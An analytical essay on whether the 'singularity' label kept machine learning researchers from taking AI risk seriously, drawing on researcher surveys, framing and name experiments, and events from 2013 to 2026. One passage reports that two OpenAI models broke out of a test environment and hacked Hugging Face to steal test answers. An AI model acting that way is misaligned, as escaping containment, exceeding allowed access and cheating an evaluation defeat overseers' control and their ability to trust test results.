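### Eight texts and 28 readers

After the 97 interviews, Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot to find out which introductions to AI safety appeal to machine learning researchers. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they describe choosing authors at random from the 2021 programmes of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 28 people went through eight essays and talks, and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The suggested reading times add up to three and a half hours,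 and the participants were paid.

The second study reused one of the essays, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), whose argument doesn't depend on a predicted date or an exponential curve. Russell considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often push the other variables to extreme values, including some that people may care about. For example, a planner who divides ten hectares between wheat and woodland, and gets credit only for the wheat, will leave no woodland. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

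| Overall place | Author | Text or talk | Author's work in 2022 | Order read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | *More is Different for AI* | Machine learning research | 3rd |
| 2 | Vael Gates | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | Postdoctoral research outside AI | 7th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Language-model research | 2nd |
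| 4 | John Schulman | *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Machine learning research | 8th |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | *Of Myths and Moonshine* | AI research | 1st |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | *Current work in AI Alignment* | Alignment research | 6th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Analysis for a grant-maker | 5th |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Philosophy, for a grant-maker | 4th |

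Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written for a machine learning audience, usually by machine learning researchers. In their comments, readers asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and anything "speculative". The three lowest-ranked texts were favourites in the effective altruism movement.

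The label explanation would predict a result like this, since Kurzweil and many early writers on AI risk were outsiders to machine learning whose work a researcher could easily call speculative. But the texts differed in author, content and style, so the ranking doesn't show which of these mattered. Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher who wrote for his own field, and the posts that Gates and Burns chose barely argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith is a philosopher whose text was entirely about existential risk. Readers may have rated him lower because of his profession, his style or his conclusion. One commenter pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have ranked first.

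Gates's talk came second even though Gates was not an AI researcher and spoke at length about existential risk, which doesn't fit a simple preference for insiders or for gentle conclusions. However, it may have helped that the talk reported interviews with the readers' colleagues, and that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid the readers. The top two talks are also too close to rank confidently. A commenter compared the average liking for Steinhardt (5.7) with that for Gates (5.4) and found that chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.29). That test treated the ratings as coming from different people, but the same people rated both, so a paired test would have been better.

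The order may have affected the ratings too. Everyone had the same reading list in the same order, and the three lowest-rated texts came fourth, fifth and sixth. By then some readers may have been tired of reading about disaster.

Gates confirmed that the authors' names were visible. Another commenter suspected that many of the complaints were about status, because a claim that seems insightful from a respected colleague can seem "speculative" from a stranger. The commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status was important but doubted there would be enough time, money or access to researchers to do this.

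One commenter objected that Gates and Burns seemed to assume the arguments were right and only needed better presentation, when many readers apparently knew the basic ideas and did not accept them. Someone who finds Carlsmith's premises weak will give his talk a low mark no matter who delivers it.

### Four readings assigned at random

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field gave each participant only one text, chosen at random. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was working.

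Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. There were four passages:

- Russell's essay.
- A warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems: Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*.
- *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated from growing computing power and better algorithms to human-level AI within a few years.
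- A WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it avoided both AGI and extinction.

Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but none of the four readings changed their beliefs much. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, though Field could not distinguish the shift from chance. Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario got much the same response as the WIRED article. Field thought this was a sign that readers' worldviews were settled.

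Random assignment removes the problem of reading order, but it doesn't separate the effect of who Russell is from the effect of what he wrote. He is an author of the field's standard textbook, and his argument is about optimisation, which is central to machine learning researchers' work. His rank also depended on the other authors. He came first of four here but only fifth of eight in Gates and Burns's study, where he was compared with other machine learning researchers.

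Field may have unintentionally shown Kurzweil's name to one group in this experiment. In the opening lines of his essay, Joy dates his unease to the day he met Kurzweil, whom he calls "deservedly famous". Field does not specify which part of the essay he used, but if his passage started at the beginning, that group read this praise of Kurzweil. Even then, the passages differed in so many other ways that the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the name.

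### "The same bullshit thinking"

Field also asked readers what they found most implausible or problematic about their passage. One replied that describing progress as so many orders of magnitude in so many years "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books". Field did not name the passage, but counting orders of magnitude is Aschenbrenner's method. The respondent described Kurzweil's thinking as extrapolating Moore's law until a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons, then concluding that the chip will be as intelligent as a person.

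An AI expert brought up Kurzweil, apparently unprompted, while judging a text about the future of AI. The remark may be partly dismissal by association, but it is also an objection to an argument, because the respondent identified a fault that the text supposedly shares with Kurzweil's work. The objection would stand without Kurzweil's name, since more hardware does not by itself make a machine think.

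Another respondent made nearly the same objection without mentioning him. This person complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, said that progress might plateau, and pointed out that if Moore's law continued forever, transistors would become smaller than the Planck length, a scale far below anything physicists can measure.

The association may still have affected how carefully the first respondent read. The summary is unfair to Kurzweil, who compared calculations per second rather than transistors and accepted that hardware alone does not think. It is probably also unfair to Aschenbrenner, who tied his orders of magnitude to the performance of successive language models, not to a count of neurons. Someone who has learned to recognise one bad argument may mistake a different argument for it and not examine the text further.

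*The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), the essay that Russell's piece answered, also contains both kinds of criticism. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, likened the singularity to a superstitious idea of divinity. He also argued that people whose progress is accelerating cannot know they will reach their goal soon if they don't know how far away it is. The comparison with religion is about what kind of belief the singularity is. The point about distance is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates, but it doesn't affect Russell's argument, because an optimiser can ruin a variable that its objective leaves out, whatever the year.

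### How many had met the arguments

Field's survey better supports a different explanation, that many researchers had never properly encountered the arguments. He asked participants how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each safety idea or knew it only by name.

| Idea | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|
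| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |

Another 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though Field's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had *heard* of it. These figures are striking for 2025 because the shutdown argument that Gates put to interviewees depends on instrumental convergence.

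Respondents who knew the AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated with that belief at −0.30, and with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated at −0.23. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

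The correlations are fairly small. Squaring them shows that familiarity accounts for about 9% and 5% of the variation in the two beliefs. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample know these terms from their work and worry a great deal, so they alone could produce much of both correlations. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety.

Although 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed with the related claim that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. And 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many respondents evidently formed a view without needing the specialist literature or its reputation.

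A survey at a public talk found that newcomers to the subject were the most likely to change their views. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the talk how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it.

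This fits the idea that unfamiliarity keeps concern low, but all the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers had not been dismissive beforehand. Only eight of the 89 people with matched answers were faculty or academic researchers, everyone had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The study does show that the organisation once called the Singularity Institute can persuade some newcomers who come to listen, but not how many people the old name kept from coming.

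### What 87 readers could reveal

Field's failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there was none. Only 87 of his 111 participants reached the final third of the survey, after the reading, which leaves about 22 in each group. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that a study should detect a real effect four times out of five. For a simple comparison of two groups of size n, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly

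d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 22 people per group, d is about 0.85.

The standard deviation for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.19 points, so 0.85 standard deviations is about one step on the five-point scale. A five-minute passage would have to move the average reader from "neutral" to "disagree". A more believable effect of 0.3 standard deviations is about a third of a step, as if one reader in three moved by one step. A comparison of two of Field's groups would have failed to detect an effect that size about five times in six.

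Field could detect somewhat smaller effects by adjusting for the answers people gave before reading. If answers before and after reading have a correlation of 0.8, this lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 0.5. Field would still miss most plausible effects of a word or a name.

### Experiments that changed only the wording or the name

No published experiment appears to have given researchers or the public the same text about AI risk with and without the word "singularity" or Kurzweil's name, though several experiments have changed other labels.

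The closest experiment is by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled about 2,100 American adults on terms such as "existential risk reduction". One group rated the term alone, another a description without the term, and a third both together. Most terms were rated lower alone than with a description, apparently because people who didn't know what they meant stayed neutral. "Longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, was rated poorly in all three versions, including the description without the word, so changing the name would probably not have helped much. Changing the name of the singularity might not help much either.

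Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested a label that sounds even more like science fiction. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva, she asked half about "killer robots" and half about "autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference to their opinions. A reader of the blog had worried that a comic-book label would make a serious issue look silly, as people had worried about "singularity". Carpenter replied that she had tested for that as well as for extra fear, and had found little of either.

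Carpenter and Kevin Young later reported in Good Authority that reminding people of science-fiction films before asking about autonomous weapons had no significant effect on the public as a whole, but made the most devoted science-fiction viewers more opposed to the weapons. If a cue mainly affects people who already have strong associations with it, "singularity" might have little effect on the public and a large effect on AI researchers, who had heard far more about it.

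The most careful recent test of wording is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took articles about AI and produced two versions of each, one describing the system in human terms and one avoiding them. The study had 815 participants, including a separate group who read warnings about AI dangers. The choice of version had little or no effect on opinions, but people who read the warnings viewed AI's impact on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. One reading session can therefore change some answers, which makes the small or absent effect of wording more informative.

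*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) describes two experiments on names for automated decision systems, the first of which compared ten terms. It concludes that the choice of term can change how people perceive and evaluate a system, and that communicators could use this strategically.

The evidence about authors' names is much stronger, and it comes from academics. For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues sent reviewers the same economics paper, varying which author, if any, was named. When only the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith was named, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection. The figure was 48% when no author was named and 65% when only Sabiou Inoua, Smith's little-known co-author, was named.

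The name also affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper. According to *Pandora's Box*, the team emailed 3,300 researchers, and 38.5% of those who saw Smith's name agreed, compared with 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's. Muehlhauser worried about this effect in 2012, though from an embarrassing name rather than an unknown one.

When these percentages are converted to the scale of Field's results, the gap between Smith and Inoua is about 0.87 standard deviations, so a study of Field's size could only just have detected the difference between a Nobel laureate and a near-unknown. The gap between showing no name and showing Inoua's is about 0.34, which makes 0.3 a reasonable target effect size for the singularity label.

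Names affect how economists judge statements as well as whole papers. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to evaluate statements with randomly assigned sources. The economists agreed less with a statement attributed to a less mainstream source, or to no source, than with the same statement attributed to a mainstream one.

The evidence from computer science is only observational. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 leading conferences and finds that newcomers to a conference write a smaller share of its papers when reviewers can see authors' names. Conferences that hide names may differ in other ways, although the analysis adjusts for their size, age and reputation.

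### The missing experiment

A direct test would change only the label on a short argument for AI risk. The abstract of the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper is a natural choice because it already mentions both "the Singularity" and Kurzweil. One group would read the abstract with those references, and another would read it with "intelligence explosion" and no mention of Kurzweil. Both versions would carry the name of an invented institute. Participants would then rate how sound the argument is, how likely its conclusion is, and whether they want to read the full paper.

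Rearranging the earlier formula gives the number of people needed:

n = 2 × (2.8/d)²

Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people in each group, or 350 in total. At Field's response rate of 10%, that means sending 3,500 invitations, which is quite possible, since AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more people. If 60% of readers dismissed the argument with the label and 50% without it, as in the illustration at the start, the study would need nearly 390 people per group and about 7,750 invitations.

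A third group could read the singularity version with an added sentence saying that the argument does not depend on Kurzweil's forecasts, an easy remedy that a supporter suggested in 2012. If the sentence brought the ratings back up, readers had probably misunderstood the claim. If the ratings stayed low, the word "singularity" was probably making readers discount the argument, though some might have skipped the added sentence.

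Like Hou and colleagues' study, the experiment should include a group who read a text with different substance, to check that the ratings can change. Hou and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test. That made sense for their purpose, but this experiment should keep such participants. If a researcher starts skimming after seeing "singularity", that is part of the effect, and excluding that person would hide it. For the same reason, the analysis should count everyone who gives up halfway.

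Some of the effect may occur even earlier, when a researcher sees a title and deletes the email. To test this, an experiment could send half the invitations with a title containing "singularity" and half with a neutral one, then compare the number of replies. Detecting a drop in the response rate from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 emails of each kind. This would have to be a separate study, because the title could affect who replies, and the people who read the two versions would then no longer be comparable.

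Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure how researchers react to the word now, not how they reacted before 2013. The organisers could recruit people who were already publishing in 2010, but those researchers have since seen AI advance a long way, which may have changed their minds about the argument, the word or both.

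## What changed after 2013, and in what order

The Singularity Institute's change of name in January 2013 looks like a crude version of the missing experiment. The institute went on making much the same argument without "Singularity" in its name, and within a few years AI risk had become far more respectable among AI researchers. People who blame the label for the subject's earlier lack of credibility can cite that order of events.

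The comparison is weak because so much else changed at the same time. Isolating the effect of the new name would require a second group of researchers who lived through the same years while the institute kept its old name, and no such group exists. There is also no good "before" measurement, because the polls of 2012 and 2013 differed from the AI Impacts surveys, which began in 2016, in both their questions and their respondents.

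The AI Impacts surveys give some idea of how large the effect of factors other than MIRI's change of name can be. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more rose by 19 percentage points. MIRI had already used its new name for three years when that period began, so something else caused the rise, unless the old name's effect was wearing off very slowly.

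### Image recognition, a book and a meeting

In October 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most of the field took up neural networks over the next few years. The contest ended less than four months before the institute announced its new name, so either event could have led a researcher to take AI risk more seriously in 2013 or 2014. The contest was much bigger news in AI laboratories.

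The vocabulary changed next. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) made the case for AI risk at book length and said in the first paragraph that the book was not about exponential growth or the ideas people group under "the singularity". He dropped the word because people had used it in too many senses, as Yudkowsky had complained in 2007, and because it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". The second reason, which concerns reputation, is the plainest statement from a leading proponent of AI risk that the word had become a burden, although Bostrom did not say whom it had put off.

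Bostrom kept the term "intelligence explosion" and also a growth curve. His first chapter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years among farmers and 6.3 years in industrial society. The doubling time shrank by a factor of about 246 and then by about 144. A further drop by either factor would bring it to between 9 and 16 days, hence Bostrom's figure of about two weeks. Kurzweil could have used the same chart, but Bostrom put little weight on it and said that the case for AI risk did not need curve-fitting.

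The association persisted despite the new wording. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, traced his ideas back two decades, to when he became a transhumanist and joined a "quasi-utopian movement" that expected the Singularity. At least one machine learning researcher who reviewed Bostrom's book thought it grew out of the idea of the singularity, which the reviewer compared to a new religion.

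Stuart Russell began to warn the public about the dangers of AI in May 2014, in a newspaper article he wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. His essay on badly specified objectives followed in November. Tegmark also helped found the Future of Life Institute that year, and it held a private meeting for AI researchers in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015.

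The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows that much of the old circle still took part. A three-hour session on Sunday afternoon, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered whether "friendly AI" was possible. Bostrom, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Bart Selman gave talks, and Vernor Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Michael Vassar and Luke Muehlhauser, who had both run the Singularity Institute, are in the group photograph, but Kurzweil is in neither the photograph nor the programme.

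The organising committee was much harder to dismiss, because its eleven members included the textbook authors Russell and Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, and both chairs of the sceptical AAAI panel. Norvig, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had all spoken at Singularity Summits, and the meeting still attracted serious researchers, which suggests that such links were not enough to drive them away. This is only weak evidence, because attending carried little risk to anyone's reputation. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could publish another person's remarks without permission.

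An open letter followed that month, calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Selman and his colleague Carla Gomes helped write it, according to *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (Ju, 2015). Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and in July the institute awarded the first grants to 37 teams. Between May 2014 and July 2015, AI risk gained a widely read book, a new set of terms, money, and famous supporters inside and outside the field.

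Conn (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute in December, claimed that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of the year and that this "all changed quickly". Conn credited Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference, the open letters and the celebrities. This is the institute's account of its own success, and one of the conference's speakers had already dated the change earlier.

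### Selman's account

Bart Selman is the best source on the change because he co-chaired the AAAI panel, which saw little cause for alarm in 2009, and helped write the open letter in 2015. He explained the change in his Puerto Rico talk, a 2017 interview and a 2021 podcast.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the talk, Selman recalled that the panel had wanted careful study but felt no urgency. Warnings about risk had come from outside AI, and the panel had found them "too alarmist" and perhaps over-hyped. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He presented the slides on 4 January 2015, before the open letter and Musk's grant. If he was right, the letter and grant cannot have started the change, although they may have spread it.

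Selman attributed the change to a series of events, mainly that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had spent decades on programs that could reason, search and plan, assuming that a description of the world would "somehow" reach those programs. Robots could not really see or hear, so most of the programs had nothing reliable to work on. Selman's example was Stanley, the driverless car that Sebastian Thrun's team entered in a desert race in 2005, which he said drove around "blind". Once a program could turn camera images into a usable description, researchers could connect it to all their older techniques, making much of the field more useful at once. Selman expected the combination to be a "game changer".

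Selman listed other causes too. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in the field on an unprecedented scale. Deep learning had succeeded with ideas from the mid-1980s because computing power and data had grown by several orders of magnitude. Many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime, and he noted that they had not expected this success.

He took deep learning's success as evidence for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly the idea that AI had been waiting for faster computers. Kurzweil had also bet on hardware, but the Singularity Institute suspected in a 2010 paper that AI was a software problem that Moore's law would not solve. So researchers changed their minds partly because of evidence that favored the futurists, on a point where the institute had deliberately kept its distance from them. The evidence made extrapolating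 from computing power look less silly than it had in 2005, though it did not vindicate Kurzweil's dates.

The slides do not mention Kurzweil or the singularity, but in them Selman noted that the early warnings came from outsiders. The panel certainly knew of Kurzweil as one such outsider, though Horvitz and Selman had named him in 2009 as the voice of utopian hopes. Selman's remark lends some support to the general claim that researchers discounted warnings from people outside the field, but it is not evidence that the word "singularity" played a special role.

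In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), Selman said he had always seen AI as a fairly academic discipline with no direct impact on society. He thought Russell was probably the first to bring value alignment "to the forefront". Selman's 2015 slides also put Russell's name in brackets after the phrase "Friendly AI by design", although Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI for well over a decade and was on the panel in the same session. Selman may have meant only that Russell was the first to persuade AI researchers, or that Russell had a more technical approach in mind. Either way, he associated the idea with Russell, a textbook author, and found it reasonable.

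The fullest version is in the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Selman said the panel had thought it "almost too early" to worry, because asking what would happen if AI worked seemed premature, and he still believed it *was* premature then. He said the change had come over the previous ten years, especially the last five. This time he began with people, naming Russell and Tegmark, and said their efforts had combined with the fact that the systems were starting to work. He then seemed about to say what would have happened otherwise, but got only as far as "if that hadn't happened" before moving on to the investment that followed. He therefore did not separate the effect of these people's efforts from that of the technical progress.

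Selman also said that the Future of Life Institute had played a crucial role, but he was a guest on the institute's podcast and may have been polite. He also slightly misremembered the size of the panel, giving it as 30 or 40 researchers, while AAAI lists 25. His slides deserve more weight because he wrote them closest to the events, and in them he put perception first.

By 2021 Selman was president of AAAI, and he believed that most AI researchers accepted safety and alignment as legitimate topics. But he could not recall seeing a paper on existential risk among the around 10,000 submissions AAAI received. He said he would welcome one.

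### Famous outsiders and killer robots

Celebrities drew public attention to AI risk in 2014 and 2015, but they annoyed some researchers. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz began their October 2015 article, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, with the "luminaries" who had pushed the subject into public view. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* more rudely accused reporters of turning a complex technology into a carnival sideshow about androids stomping on skulls.

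Kambhampati (2015), an AI researcher at Arizona State University, made a related complaint at a major AI conference that summer. In *Don't think of a Killer Robot*, he welcomed the attention but worried that much of the debate was about "stopping evil AI", and that his colleagues were reacting to this framing instead of offering their own. Two years after the institute changed its name, researchers still felt that outsiders were misrepresenting their field, and they objected to the image of a killer robot.

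### Dropping the catastrophe too

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in June 2016, gave machine learning researchers safety problems they could work on. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases, or switch off its own camera because it is rewarded for not seeing any mess. The paper sorts such accidents into five research problems and connects each to existing work. Its authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

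"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. The paper changed the argument as well as the label. It left out the intelligence explosion and the end of humanity, so a researcher could admire it and still think AI risk was nonsense. The growth of AI safety as a research field after 2016 is therefore poor evidence that a better vocabulary had won people over to the old argument.

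The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, revived the old conclusion in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, although Ng had cited Bengio in 2015 as a critic of such fears.

Hinton and Bengio both explained the change by saying that they now expected advanced AI sooner. When Hinton left Google that month, he told Cade Metz of *The New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer thought so. In July, Bengio testified to the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take a few years or a few decades. ChatGPT had appeared the previous November and GPT-4 in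 March. Neither man attributed his earlier lack of concern to the subject's association with Kurzweil.

These accounts are retrospective. A scientist would much rather say "the evidence changed" than "I used to ignore this because cranks believed it", so silence about the label is only weak evidence that it had no influence. However, the timing supports Hinton's and Bengio's accounts. They spoke out within months of a large jump in what AI could do, ten years after the institute changed its name and nine years after Bostrom explained why he avoided the word "singularity".

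### The word comes back

If the word "singularity" had been making AI risk less credible, its return should have done some harm. The heads of AI companies brought it back. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025. It opens by declaring that humanity is past the event horizon and "the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). The title and first line mix all three of the schools that Yudkowsky had tried to keep apart. The event horizon is Vinge's image, a takeoff belongs to the intelligence explosion, and gentle, steady progress is closer to Kurzweil.

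Musk took up the word in January 2026, when he said on Peter Diamandis's podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he described it as the way to an era of extraordinary abundance. He was using the word in its old sense, and Diamandis had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that in February Musk saw the beginning of the singularity in a social network for AI agents.

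Hassabis chose the word with more care. He ended Google's developer conference in May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand. They evidently knew the word might cause trouble. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he combined it with a warning that society had only a few years to prepare for AGI.

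On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Within days Altman said "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Musk wrote much the same sentence in response to a post about AI advances that included the break-out, and that Altman expected the singularity to be "hugely positive".

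In December, however, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve" of the singularity, though in July he had said it was already happening. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in the same interview he called for limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement, a newer name for Good's loop, may go. He was not very confident that a company could start it at full speed without something going wrong for people. Altman, the best-known user of the word "singularity", was now giving the institute's old warning alongside promises of nanobots and a space elevator.

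The word "singularity" still attracted ridicule. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) said that Altman's pronouncements often read like a teenager's first science-fiction novel. Electrek (2026) compared Musk's announcements with his missed forecasts and suspected that he was trying to attach Tesla to the excitement about AI. *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, was more precise. Marcus argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that people may never identify a single magic moment, and he considered Hassabis's "foothills" a safer claim. The critics of 2026 mostly suspected believers of trying to sell something, whereas *IEEE Spectrum*'s editor had suspected them in 2008 of wanting to live forever.

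### A letter that avoids it

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

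The letter states the core of Good's argument. It says that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". But it uses neither "singularity" nor "intelligence explosion". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the 70 public comments that signatories had left by that evening, and they show which words these people chose for themselves:

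| Term | Comments that use it |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement, or RSI | 3 |
| Intelligence explosion | 2 |
| Singularity | 1 |
| Kurzweil | 0 |

Only Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, used the word "singularity". He agreed with Hassabis about the foothills and called the break-out a clear warning sign. Most of the others wrote about speed, competition and control. Several briefly described changing their minds. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google testing what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, had worked in AI for a decade and was surprised every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said things were moving a lot faster than he had expected even a year earlier. None of them mentioned having once been put off by futurists.

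The signatories are not a representative sample of AI researchers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary published the next day, reproduces Andrew Trask's rough count of the share of employees who signed: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. People worried about AI risk founded Anthropic and have tended to seek jobs there. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose talk Gates and Burns's readers rated lowest in 2022, signed as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. Opinion in the field can therefore shift because people with different views join it, even if nobody changes their mind.

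The letter's wording was a compromise. The same commentary praises its drafters for writing "pace" instead of the "pause" of earlier campaigns, and for not spelling out the worst dangers, because both choices let more people sign. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought the compromise went too far. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or machines that replace humanity, and feared that readers would take the bland phrase to mean the first when many signatories meant the second. MIRI's predecessor had faced the opposite problem, losing readers who saw a provocative word and imagined a claim it was not making.

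### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts for 2012 to 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The singularity label | Concern grows once the word has gone and suffers when it returns | Concern grew after 2013, and over 1,100 company employees signed the letter after the word's return |
| Technical progress | Researchers change their minds soon after AI gains new abilities, whatever words are in use | Selman, Hinton, Bengio and several signatories describe this |
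| Respected messengers | Concern spreads when insiders take up the argument | Selman credits Russell, but also the systems starting to work |
| New money | More people work on safety once there are grants and jobs | Research grew after 2015, much of it on problems short of catastrophe |
| New vocabulary | Milder wording wins wider support | The letters of 2015 and 2026 attracted prominent researchers |

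Technical progress best explains why opinion moved at particular times and kept moving long after the renaming. But it doesn't by itself explain why the median AI Impacts respondent thought an extremely bad outcome no more likely in 2023 than in 2016, although AI had improved enormously. Progress seems to have persuaded researchers that the problem was closer and more worth working on, but not that disaster was more likely. One would expect this if the main obstacle had been Ng's objection that the danger was too remote. Some researchers saw the same progress and did not change their minds, including LeCun and Jordan, who were still calling takeover or superintelligence science fiction in 2026.

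The effects of the messengers and the money are not fully separate from the effect of progress, because progress produced some of both. Hinton and Bengio became messengers for AI safety after seeing what language models could do, and companies paid for safety teams once they had products that could misbehave. An analysis that held messengers and money constant would therefore underestimate the effect of progress and attribute too much to the label.

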